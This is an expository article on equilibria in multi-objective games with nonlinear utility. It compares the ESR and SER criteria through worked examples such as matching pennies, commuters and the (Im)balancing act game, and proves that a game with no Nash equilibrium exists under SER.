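# Equilibria among agents that each pursue several objectives with nonlinear utility

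## Games in which each player receives several payoffs

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. In its standard models, every outcome gives each player a single number, and a player prefers the outcome with the larger number. But many real choices affect several objectives. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a controller that schedules household appliances and has to keep the electricity bill low while staying close to the running times the residents want. In a multi-objective game, each player receives a list of numbers, one for each objective.

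As in ordinary game theory, the central question is which outcomes are stable and whether any exist. Randomness makes this harder to answer because a player can evaluate uncertain results in two ways. It can value each possible outcome and average those values, or it can average the outcomes and value that average. When players weigh their objectives nonlinearly, the two methods can lead to different stable outcomes, and some games have no stable outcome under the second.

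### An ordinary game and its equilibrium

Matching pennies has two players, Even and Odd. Each secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and they reveal their coins together. If the coins match, Even wins a penny from Odd; otherwise, Odd wins a penny from Even. The table gives Even's payoff first in each cell.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Even: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

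A normal-form game has a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A pure strategy is one fixed action, such as always showing heads. A mixed strategy draws an action from a probability distribution at every play, and its payoff is the expected payoff, which is the average over all combinations of actions weighted by their probabilities.

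A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell the loser would gain by turning its coin over. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability *q*. Even then expects *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. If *q* is above 1/2, Even does best by always showing heads, but Odd's best reply is then to always show tails, which contradicts *q* > 1/2. The reverse argument rules out *q* below 1/2. Even's two actions earn the same only at *q* = 1/2, and the same calculation for Odd shows that Even must also show heads with probability 1/2. The equilibrium is for both to toss fair coins.

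John Nash proved that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gives a proof about a page long, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) develops the wider theory. The short proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations in which every player gives a best response to it. An equilibrium is a combination that belongs to its own set of responses. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so the limit of a sequence of best responses is a best response to the limit of the combinations they respond to. Each set of responses is also convex, which means that any blend of two best responses in it is a best response. Given these two properties, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that an equilibrium exists.

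The convexity step holds because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so an equal mix of two strategies earns the average of their payoffs. This can fail when players have several objectives and nonlinear utility.

### Vectors in the table

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes two commuters, X and Y, who make the same journey by taxi or train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time. A train ticket costs 5, and the ride takes 30. If both commuters choose the taxi, they split the fare. Each commuter's payoff is a pair (cost, time), with both numbers negative because less of either is better. X's pair is listed first.

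| | Y: taxi | Y: train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **X: taxi** | (−10, −10); (−10, −10) | (−20, −10); (−5, −30) |
| **X: train** | (−5, −30); (−20, −10) | (−5, −30); (−5, −30) |

A vector payoff is a list of numbers, one for each objective. A multi-objective normal-form game is a one-shot game with finitely many players and actions in which every player receives a vector payoff. Each player *i* has a finite action set Aᵢ and a function pᵢ that assigns a vector pᵢ(a) of *d* numbers to every combination of actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where *d* is the number of objectives.

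Mixed strategies carry over without change. If player *j* chooses action aⱼ with probability sⱼ(aⱼ) and the players randomise independently, the combination a comes up with probability

Pr(a) = s₁(a₁) × s₂(a₂) × … × sₙ(aₙ),

and player *i*'s expected payoff is the vector Σₐ Pr(a) pᵢ(a), an average for each objective separately. If Y tosses a fair coin between taxi and train, for instance, X can expect (−15, −10) from the taxi and (−5, −30) from the train.

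The usual way of comparing single payoffs does not carry over to games with several payoffs per player. When Y takes the taxi, X must choose between (−10, −10) and (−5, −30). The taxi is faster and the train is cheaper, but the table does not show whether time or money matters more to X. It is therefore not yet clear what "no player gains" means in the definition of equilibrium.

### Utility functions and their shapes

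A utility function fills the gap. It is a rule u that turns a player's vector payoff into one number, and each player has its own, so two players who receive the same vector may disagree about how good it is. Here are four examples for a vector (x, y):

- A weighted sum, u = w₁x + w₂y, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Utility functions of this form are linear; all others are nonlinear.
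- A product, u = xy, which is high only when both objectives do reasonably well.
- A sum of squares, u = x² + y², which rewards a large amount of one objective more than moderate amounts of both.
- A minimum threshold, for example u = 1 if x is at least 1 and u = 0 otherwise.

The choice of utility function can change the equilibria even when the payoff table stays the same. Suppose both commuters use a weighted sum. With equal weights, the taxi is worth −10 to X if Y also takes it and −15 if Y does not, while the train is always worth −17.5, so X takes the taxi whatever Y does. With a weight of 0.7 on cost, the taxi is worth −10 if Y also takes it and −17 if Y does not, while the train is worth −12.5, so X prefers to do whatever Y does. There are then two equilibria, one where both take the taxi and one where both take the train.

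Researchers usually assume that utility does not fall when an objective improves. The product and the sum of squares satisfy this assumption when payoffs are not negative, as is the case in every example below.

Whether equilibria exist will turn out to depend largely on how a player ranks a blend of two vectors against the vectors themselves. Take vectors v and z and a number λ between 0 and 1. A utility function is quasiconcave if a blend is always worth at least as much as the worse of the two:

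u(λv + (1 − λ)z) ≥ min{u(v), u(z)}.

It is quasiconvex if a blend is always worth at most as much as the better of the two:

u(λv + (1 − λ)z) ≤ max{u(v), u(z)}.

Take (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose equal blend is (2, 2). The product is 3 at both original vectors and 4 at the blend, which is consistent with quasiconcavity and rules out quasiconvexity. The sum of squares is 10 at both original vectors and 8 at the blend, which is consistent with quasiconvexity and rules out quasiconcavity. More generally, the product is quasiconcave for all non-negative payoffs, and the sum of squares is quasiconvex everywhere. Roughly, a player with quasiconcave utility likes compromises and a player with quasiconvex utility likes extremes. A weighted sum is both quasiconcave and quasiconvex. So is the threshold above, but it is discontinuous, which will matter for theorems that require continuous utility.

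Concavity is a stronger condition than quasiconcavity. A function is concave if its value at a blend of two points is always at least the corresponding blend of its values at those points. The product is not concave. It equals 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (2, 2), so concavity would require a value of at least 2 at the midpoint (1, 1), but the product there is 1. A function is convex if its value at a blend is always at most the corresponding blend of its values, and the sum of squares meets this condition.

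### Two ways to value a random result

A player with a utility function can rank any two payoff vectors, but it also needs a rule for ranking mixed strategies, which lead to several vectors with various probabilities. There are two natural rules.

Expected scalarised returns, or ESR, is the criterion that applies the utility function to each outcome and then takes the expectation:

ESR = Σₐ Pr(a) uᵢ(pᵢ(a)).

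Scalarised expected returns, or SER, takes the expected payoff vector first and then applies the utility function to it:

SER = uᵢ(Σₐ Pr(a) pᵢ(a)).

To scalarise a vector is to turn it into a single number. ESR applies the utility function before averaging and SER applies it after, which can give very different results. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who cares equally about speed and comfort and whose utility is the product of the two. Suppose the trip is equally likely to yield (0, 2) or (2, 0). Each outcome has a utility of 0, so ESR = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0. The average vector is (1, 1), so SER = 1 × 1 = 1. The commute is worthless if each trip is judged separately but reasonably balanced if judged over a week, and the payoff table doesn't show which criterion applies.

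The direction of the gap depends on the utility function. The next table applies all four examples to the same pair of trips.

| Utility function | Value of (0, 2) | Value of (2, 0) | ESR | SER, the value of (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Threshold, x at least 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

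By Jensen's inequality, ESR is never below SER for a convex function, such as the sum of squares, and never above it for a concave function. The product is neither convex nor concave, so either ESR or SER can be larger. If the two trips were (0, 0) and (2, 2), ESR would be 2 and SER would be 1. The same is true of the threshold function. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 in the table lowers SER to 0 and leaves ESR at 0.5.

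The right criterion depends on what the player, or the person it acts for, cares about. In *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) write that SER fits when a game repeats many times and the player's satisfaction depends on the average payoff, while ESR fits when it depends on the payoff of a single play. Their earlier survey illustrates each case with a commuter. One must keep to a monthly travel budget and arrive on time at least 75% of the time, so the results over the whole month matter. The other cannot be late on any day, so a good average is not enough.

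For linear utility the choice makes no difference. Write pₖ(a) for a player's payoff in objective k. Then

ESR = Σₐ Pr(a) Σₖ wₖpₖ(a) = Σₖ wₖ Σₐ Pr(a) pₖ(a) = SER.

The middle step only changes the order of two finite sums. Since the two criteria give every mixed strategy the same value, the game has the same Nash equilibria under both, as Rădulescu and colleagues prove formally. Conversely, if ESR and SER agree for every lottery over vectors, the utility function must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. The criteria can therefore disagree only when utility is nonlinear. Most earlier theory dealt only with linear utility, which helps explain why the distinction went largely unexamined in games for so long.

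### The (Im)balancing act game

The running example is a small game from the same article. Two players each choose left (L), middle (M) or right (R). Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column. Both receive the same payoff vector, so each cell lists only one vector.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
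| **Player 1: R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Player 1's utility is u₁ = x² + y², and player 2's is u₂ = xy. Player 1 therefore prefers unbalanced payoff vectors and player 2 prefers balanced ones, which gives the game its name.

The two numbers in a cell always sum to 4, and so do those in any average of cells. Moving one cell right or down in the table shifts one unit from the first objective to the second. The players therefore disagree only about how evenly the total is split between the objectives. Since (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, every vector in the game satisfies u₁ + 2u₂ = 16, so whatever raises one player's utility lowers the other's. At (4, 0) player 1 has 16 and player 2 has 0; at (2, 2) they have 8 and 4. In that respect the game resembles matching pennies. Whether it also has an equilibrium, as matching pennies does, depends on which criterion the players follow.

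Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, define an equilibrium for each of the three main views of stability in these games. In all three, a set of strategies is stable if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, but the views differ on what doing better means. In the first (ESR), players value each outcome and average the values, and a player does better by raising that average. In the second (SER), players value their average payoff vector, and a player does better by moving to an average vector it values more. The third, Pareto–Nash equilibrium, assumes no utility function, and a player does better by improving one objective without worsening another.

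## First view: value each outcome, then average

ESR, which applies the utility function to each outcome and then averages, is the multi-objective form of expected utility theory, under which a player should choose the option with the highest average utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to one's ends. A player who accepts its axioms has to follow ESR, however many objectives it has. If every player follows ESR, the game always has an equilibrium.

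### Why average utilities and not payoffs

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences amount to ranking lotteries by average utility. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. In a multi-objective game the outcomes are payoff vectors, and a mixed strategy amounts to a lottery over them once the other players' strategies are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms, which apply to any lotteries A, B and C:

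- Completeness: the player prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: B is at least as good as A exactly when "B with probability *p*, otherwise C" is at least as good as "A with probability *p*, otherwise C", for any *p* above 0.

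Completeness is already a substantial assumption for a player with several objectives, since it rules out one who has no view on how much money an hour is worth. But independence is the axiom that separates ESR from SER. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a commuter gets C or gets to choose between A and B. The commuter faces that choice only if C is no longer possible, so C gives it no reason to change its mind about A and B.

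Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated this condition. *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (2016) credits Nash and the economist Jacob Marschak with stating it first, and *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* dates both publications to 1950, the year of Nash's short equilibrium proof.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a player satisfies the four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks all the lotteries as the player does. The proof constructs this function for a finite set of payoff vectors, of which the player likes *b* best and *w* least. By continuity, each vector v has a probability u(v) at which the player is indifferent between getting v for certain and a lottery that gives *b* with probability u(v) and *w* otherwise.

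Now take a lottery that gives v₁ with probability p₁, v₂ with probability p₂, and so on. By independence, the player can swap each vector for its matching lottery between *b* and *w* and be no better or worse off. After all the swaps only *b* and *w* remain, and the total chance of *b* is

p₁u(v₁) + p₂u(v₂) + …

The player prefers a higher chance of *b*, so it must rank lotteries by this sum, which is each lottery's expected utility. This reasoning does not involve averaging the vectors themselves.

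Averaging the vectors first can violate independence. Suppose the commuter, whose utility is speed times comfort, applies that utility to the average trip. It is indifferent between (0, 2) and (2, 0), since each is worth 0. By independence, it should stay indifferent after each is mixed equally with (2, 0). But an equal chance of (0, 2) and (2, 0) averages to (1, 1), which is worth 1, while (2, 0) mixed with itself is still worth 0. Preferring the first mixture is hard to defend if the commuter makes only one trip, because that trip will be either slow or uncomfortable, and worth 0 in both cases.

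### Reducing the game to an ordinary one

Under ESR, a multi-objective game is an ordinary game in disguise. The proof by Rădulescu and colleagues keeps the players and their actions, and in every cell a it replaces player *i*'s payoff vector with the single number

fᵢ(a) = uᵢ(pᵢ(a)).

The result is the trade-off game. Player *i*'s expected payoff in this game is Σₐ Pr(a) fᵢ(a), which equals Σₐ Pr(a) uᵢ(pᵢ(a)), the player's ESR in the original game. A change of strategy therefore changes a player's expected payoff in the trade-off game and ESR in the original game by the same amount, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. By Nash's theorem, every finite trade-off game has at least one, so every finite multi-objective normal-form game has a Nash equilibrium under ESR.

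This theorem puts no condition on the utility functions. They may curve, jump at a threshold, or fall as an objective improves, because the trade-off game uses only their values in finitely many cells. Expected utility is linear in a player's own probabilities, however nonlinear utility is in the payoffs. Any mixture of two best responses is therefore also a best response, which gives the convexity that Nash's proof requires.

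Correlated equilibrium carries over in the same way. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers heading towards each other each choose to swerve or drive on. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7.

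Suppose that half the time the device tells both drivers to swerve, a quarter of the time it tells only the first to swerve, and a quarter of the time only the second. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, and expects 4⅔ from either action. Neither gains by disobeying, and each expects 5¼ overall, compared with 4⅔ when both randomise independently in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

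Under ESR, the numbers in such a table can just as well be utilities of payoff vectors. Let σ(a) be the probability that the device recommends the combination a, and write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player *i*. The device's distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [fᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − fᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

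where the sum runs over all a₋ᵢ. These inequalities are linear in the probabilities σ, so linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can solve them efficiently. The utility functions enter only through the fixed numbers fᵢ, so their shape makes the computation no harder.

### The (Im)balancing act game under ESR

Applying u₁ = x² + y² and u₂ = xy to each cell of the running example gives this trade-off game, with player 1's utility first:

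| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1: L** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Player 1: M** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Player 1: R** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. Each row has one cell worth 4 to player 2, who would switch to it from any other cell in that row. But from each cell worth 4 to player 2, player 1 can gain by changing rows.

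Rădulescu and colleagues give a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 plays L and R with probability 1/2 each and player 2 always plays M. Against M, player 1 gets 10 from L, 8 from M and 10 from R, so it can't do better than mixing L and R. Against player 1's mixture, player 2 expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 from L, 3 from M and 2 from R, so M is its best response. The equilibrium utilities are 10 for player 1 and 3 for player 2.

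Player 1 can also mix unequally. If it plays L with probability *p* and R otherwise, player 2 expects 4(1 − *p*) from L, 3 from M and 4*p* from R. M is a best response when *p* is between 1/4 and 3/4, and every such *p* gives an equilibrium. These are the game's only equilibria, and in all of them player 1's utility is 10 and player 2's is 3.

Each play of this equilibrium produces either (3, 1) or (1, 3), so player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 3 every time. With equal mixing, the average vector is (2, 2), which would be worth 8 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, but no play produces it. For players who care about single plays, valuing the average vector would understate player 1's utility and overstate player 2's.

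### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

Under ESR, equilibria depend on more than how a utility function ranks outcomes. The product xy and its cube (xy)³ rank all the vectors in the game identically but lead to different equilibria. The difference comes from how player 2 ranks (3, 1) against a gamble between (2, 2) and (4, 0). The table gives the chance of (2, 2) at which player 2 is indifferent between (3, 1) and the gamble, and the probabilities *p* of L in player 1's mixture for which M remains a best response.

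| Player 2's utility | Values of (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) | Chance of (2, 2) that matches (3, 1) | Values of *p* for which M is a best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xy | 0, 3, 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| (xy)² | 0, 9, 16 | 9/16 | 7/16 to 9/16 |
| (xy)³ | 0, 27, 64 | 27/64 | None |

When player 1 mixes L and R equally, player 2 can get a 50% chance of (2, 2) by playing L. If utility is the product or its square, that gamble is worse than the (3, 1) or (1, 3) from M. If utility is the cube, the gamble is better, so the equilibrium disappears. In the only equilibrium that replaces it, both players mix L and R equally. The result is (2, 2) half the time and a completely lopsided vector the other half, so (3, 1) and (1, 3) never occur.

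Tewolde (2021) shows in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that, among transformations that change each player's utility cell by cell, only positive affine ones preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. Such a transformation multiplies a player's utilities by a positive constant and may add an amount that depends only on the other players' actions. Utilities that carry this much information are called cardinal, as opposed to ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes.

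By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a player's choices among lotteries determine a cardinal utility function, up to a positive multiple and an added constant. But the theorem guarantees only that the expected value of *some* function represents the player's preferences. If a designer picks xy because it ranks sure outcomes sensibly, the axioms give no reason to average xy rather than another function with the same ranking. For users who can't state a utility function directly, Rădulescu and colleagues mention asking them to score or rank possible outcomes. For ESR, ranking sure outcomes isn't enough. Users would also have to compare gambles, such as (3, 1) for certain against a 60% chance of (2, 2) and a 40% chance of (4, 0).

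### Players who care about a long-run average

A harder case for ESR is a player whose satisfaction depends on many plays together. Röpke and colleagues describe an athlete who shares a small gym with a neighbour and whose utility is the product of two objectives, cardiovascular health and strength. When the neighbour runs, the athlete gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting weights. Both vectors are worth 4, so the trade-off game gives the athlete no reason to mix the two rather than run at every session. Yet an athlete who splits the sessions evenly averages (2.5, 2.5), which is worth 6.25. The trade-off game discards the difference between the two kinds of session, which the athlete needs to plan a balanced routine.

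Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain the usual distinction between ESR and SER in terms of episodes, which are complete runs of a task. In their version of ESR, the utility function applies to the total reward from an episode, which may contain many actions. The modeller therefore partly decides what counts as one outcome.

Defenders of expected utility theory can use this to answer the gym example. They can say that the athlete cares about the whole training season, so the modeller should not treat each session as a separate outcome. If the season is the outcome, the athlete can value its average result and still satisfy independence.

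The same strategy has a long history in disputes over independence. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. In a second choice, the 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options pay nothing under both, and many people now prefer the chance of $2,500. Independence implies that this change should not reverse their choice, because it is the same for both options. Some theorists respond by giving up independence. Others say that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings extra regret, which makes it a different outcome from winning nothing in the second choice. If the outcomes are described to include this regret, the choices no longer violate independence.

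The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that a theorist could make any choice fit the theory by redescribing its outcomes, so the theory would rule nothing out. This objection applies less to the athlete's case than to Allais's, because a season's average is in the same units as the original payoffs and anyone can calculate it from the sessions, whereas the size of someone's regret can't be calculated from the payoff table.

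The reply helps defend the axioms more than it helps analyse the single-session trade-off game. If the outcome is the season, the athlete chooses among whole training schedules. A season of 30 sessions allows 2³⁰ fixed schedules, more than a billion, not counting those that react to what the neighbour does. The larger game is still finite, so it has an equilibrium under ESR, but the four cells of the one-session table are not enough to find it.

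## Second view: average the payoffs, then value the average

The athlete in the shared gym only has to average the payoff vectors for running and lifting, then apply the utility function to the result, to see that an even split beats always running. This is SER, and its supporters argue that it suits any player who uses the same strategy repeatedly and cares about what the strategy yields overall. Under SER, however, some games no longer have a Nash equilibrium.

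### When the average is what matters

The commuter with a monthly travel budget is one such player. In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues also describe a team that goes on quests together in an online role-playing game. Every member expects the same experience points, currency and equipment from a given quest, but the members value these rewards differently, so they may disagree about which quests to choose. Because they will play many quests, each member cares more about the average reward than about the reward from any single quest.

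SER also requires less information about the user. Under ESR, players average their utilities, so replacing the product xy with its cube changes the equilibria of the (Im)balancing act game. Under SER, a player applies the utility function last and only compares the results, so two functions that rank all payoff vectors identically always lead to the same choices. The user therefore only has to rank average payoff vectors, not compare gambles. An analyst can also describe each strategy to the user by its average payoff on each objective, whereas under ESR the user would need to know how likely each outcome is.

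The case for SER is weakest for decisions made only once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who has only one chance to choose a treatment. A good average over many patients does not help this patient if the treatment goes badly. The guide also rejects any randomised reservoir plan that might open the dam gates and drain all the water, however good the plan's other outcomes.

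### A criterion from planning and learning

SER comes from research on single agents. The standard model there is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a vector of rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the vector of expected total rewards, usually with less weight on later rewards. Applying the utility function to this vector gives SER.

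According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is the most common criterion in multi-objective planning and learning, while game theorists have mostly used ESR. Rădulescu and colleagues add that authors in both fields rarely state or explain their choice.

Some researchers doubt that agents need several objectives. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If so, a designer should be able to convert every reward vector into a number in advance and use standard methods.

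An example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White (1982) also shows how this conversion can go wrong. An agent repeatedly chooses among three actions, which yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and its user's utility is the product of the two objectives. If the designer applies the product to each reward, the actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, so the agent always takes the third and averages (1, 1). If it instead divided its time evenly between the first two, it would average (1.5, 1.5), which is better on both objectives.

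Applying the utility function to the total from a whole run, as sequential versions of ESR do, avoids this mistake but makes planning harder. Most standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the next reward and the value of everything after it. A nonlinear utility of the total doesn't split this way. If the utility is the product, an agent that has collected (4, 0) needs more of the second objective, while one that has collected (0, 4) needs more of the first. The best next action therefore depends on past rewards as well as the current state.

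Under SER, the utility of the total still can't be broken into a sum of separate utilities, but the expected total can be added up separately for each objective. Roijers and colleagues explain how planners can use this if policies may randomise and utility never falls when an objective improves. A planner then needs to compute only a set of policies that contains a best one for every weighted sum of the objectives. Some mixture of these policies is optimal for the user, whatever the exact utility function. The planner can therefore do most of the computation before anyone specifies that function.

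Nor can a designer reproduce SER by choosing a cleverer utility function and averaging its values. Take the commuter whose utility is speed times comfort and whose possible trips yield (0, 2) and (2, 0). Under SER, an even mixture is worth 1 and each trip alone is worth 0. Now let v be any function of payoff vectors. If the first trip has probability *p*, the expected value of the mixture is

*p* v(0, 2) + (1 − *p*) v(2, 0).

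This always lies between v(0, 2) and v(2, 0), so ESR applied to single trips can never rank a mixture strictly above all the outcomes in it, although a commuter who wants balance over many trips would.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective by which policy rankings each can express. It identifies five that can each express a task that none of the other four can. One of the five applies a nonlinear function to an expected total, which is SER with a single objective.

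### From one trip to many

SER and ESR are closely related when a player values many plays together. Suppose the same commuter cares about the average of T independent trips, each equally likely to yield (0, 2) or (2, 0). The two objectives sum to 2 on every trip, so if the first averages 1 + D, the second averages 1 − D. The utility of the average is then

(1 + D)(1 − D) = 1 − D².

On a single trip, the first objective is either 1 above or 1 below its mean of 1, so its variance is 1. Averaging T independent trips divides the variance by T. Since D has a mean of 0, the expected value of D² is this variance, and

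expected utility of the average = 1 − 1/T.

For one trip, the expected utility of the average is 0, the ESR value. For two trips it is 1/2, because half the time the trips differ and their average, (1, 1), is worth 1, and half the time they are the same and their average is worth 0. As T grows, the expected utility approaches 1, the SER value.

The table gives the corresponding values for three of the utility functions introduced earlier. The threshold function equals 1 if the first objective averages at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

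| Utility function | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 20 | T = 100 | Limit as T grows | SER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 1 |

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent plays is very likely to be close to the expected vector. If utility is continuous, the utility of that average is close to the SER value. This reasoning fails for the threshold function, which jumps exactly at the expected vector. The first objective averages just below 1 almost half the time, however many trips the commuter makes. For the same reason, a commuter who is on time with probability exactly 75% meets a 75% target under SER but misses it in about half of all long periods.

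Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, study the same gap for an agent whose objective depends on how often it visits each state and takes each action. They compare the expected objective over K independent runs with the objective applied to expected frequencies. For strongly convex objectives, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, they prove that the gap is at least a constant times the variance of a single run, divided by K. The sum of squares is strongly convex, so the same inequality applied to the commuter gives a gap of at least 2/T, and the actual gap is exactly 2/T, as in the table.

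How much this matters depends on how many runs count. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) considers a planner that optimises for infinitely many runs when only *n* will count. If the objective doesn't change too steeply, the resulting loss is at most proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many runs cut the bound to a tenth. For a single run, the loss can be large. The paper gives the example of engineers who train a robot in a simulator and then judge it on one attempt in the real world.

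The link between the criteria partly answers the objection that SER violates independence, because the violation matters only if someone applies SER to a single trip. A commuter who cares about the average of 100 trips can treat all 100 as one outcome. SER closely approximates this commuter's preferences, because an even mixture of the two trips, repeated 100 times, is very likely to give a balanced average.

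The answer is only partial because the calculation assumes the commuter draws each trip independently. If the commuter strictly alternated between (0, 2) and (2, 0), the average over any even number of trips would be exactly (1, 1), which is worth 1, more than the 1 − 1/T from independent draws. In a game, the other players might notice a pattern and respond to it, or change their own behaviour partway through the block. SER gives the value of a long block only if everyone keeps drawing from the same distribution.

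### A game without an equilibrium

Rădulescu and colleagues use the (Im)balancing act game to prove that a Nash equilibrium need not exist under SER. Player 1's utility is x² + y² and player 2's is xy, where x and y are the two objectives. The proof is short if x and y instead stand for what each player adds to the second objective.

L adds 0 to the second objective, M adds 1 and R adds 2. Let x be the average amount that player 1 adds and y the average amount that player 2 adds. By mixing actions, each player can choose any value from 0 to 2. The second objective averages x + y, and the two objectives always sum to 4, so the expected payoff vector is

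(4 − x − y, x + y).

The vector is balanced when x + y = 2. Writing z = x + y − 2 for the departure from balance turns the vector into (2 − z, 2 + z), and the utilities are

u₁ = (2 − z)² + (2 + z)² = 8 + 2z²,

u₂ = (2 − z)(2 + z) = 4 − z².

Player 1 therefore wants z as far from 0 as possible, and player 2 wants it to be exactly 0.

Suppose that some pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Whatever x is, player 2 can choose y = 2 − x, which is always between 0 and 2. This makes z equal to 0 and gives player 2 a utility of 4, the highest it can get. In equilibrium, player 2 must already have this utility, so z = 0 and player 1's utility is 8. But if player 1 switches from x to a different value x′, then z becomes x′ − x and player 1's utility rises to

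8 + 2(x′ − x)².

Player 1 can always gain by switching to another value between 0 and 2, so the game has no equilibrium. The same proof works if the players can choose only L and R, since mixtures of these two actions cover every value from 0 to 2.

The game doesn't have an approximate equilibrium with small gains from deviating, either, because at every pair of strategies at least one player can gain 2/3 or more on these utility scales. Player 2 can always gain z² by restoring balance. Player 1 can always reach a utility of at least 10 by playing L or R, so it can gain at least 2 − 2z². If z² is 2/3 or more, player 2 can gain at least 2/3; if z² is less than 2/3, player 1 can gain more than 2/3.

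The next table starts from an equilibrium under ESR and lets the players take turns choosing a best response under SER.

| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Expected vector | u₁, u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | L or R, equally likely | M | (2, 2) | 8, 4 |
| 1: player 1 moves | L | M | (3, 1) | 10, 3 |
| 2: player 2 moves | L | R | (2, 2) | 8, 4 |
| 3: player 1 moves | R | R | (0, 4) | 16, 0 |
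| 4: player 2 moves | R | L | (2, 2) | 8, 4 |
| 5: player 1 moves | L | L | (4, 0) | 16, 0 |
| 6: player 2 moves | L | R | (2, 2) | 8, 4 |

Step 6 returns the players to their position after step 2, so the cycle repeats. The learning agents that Rădulescu and colleagues simulated in this game also did not converge.

### Why mixing does not help

Matching pennies has a similar conflict, but it still has an equilibrium because each player can toss a fair coin without lowering their expected payoff when the other does the same.

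In the (Im)balancing act game under SER, player 1 loses utility by mixing. If player 2 plays M, player 1's expected payoff vector is (3, 1) from L and (1, 3) from R, and each is worth 10. An even mixture of L and R gives the average vector (2, 2), which is worth only 8. L and R are both best responses, but no mixture of them is.

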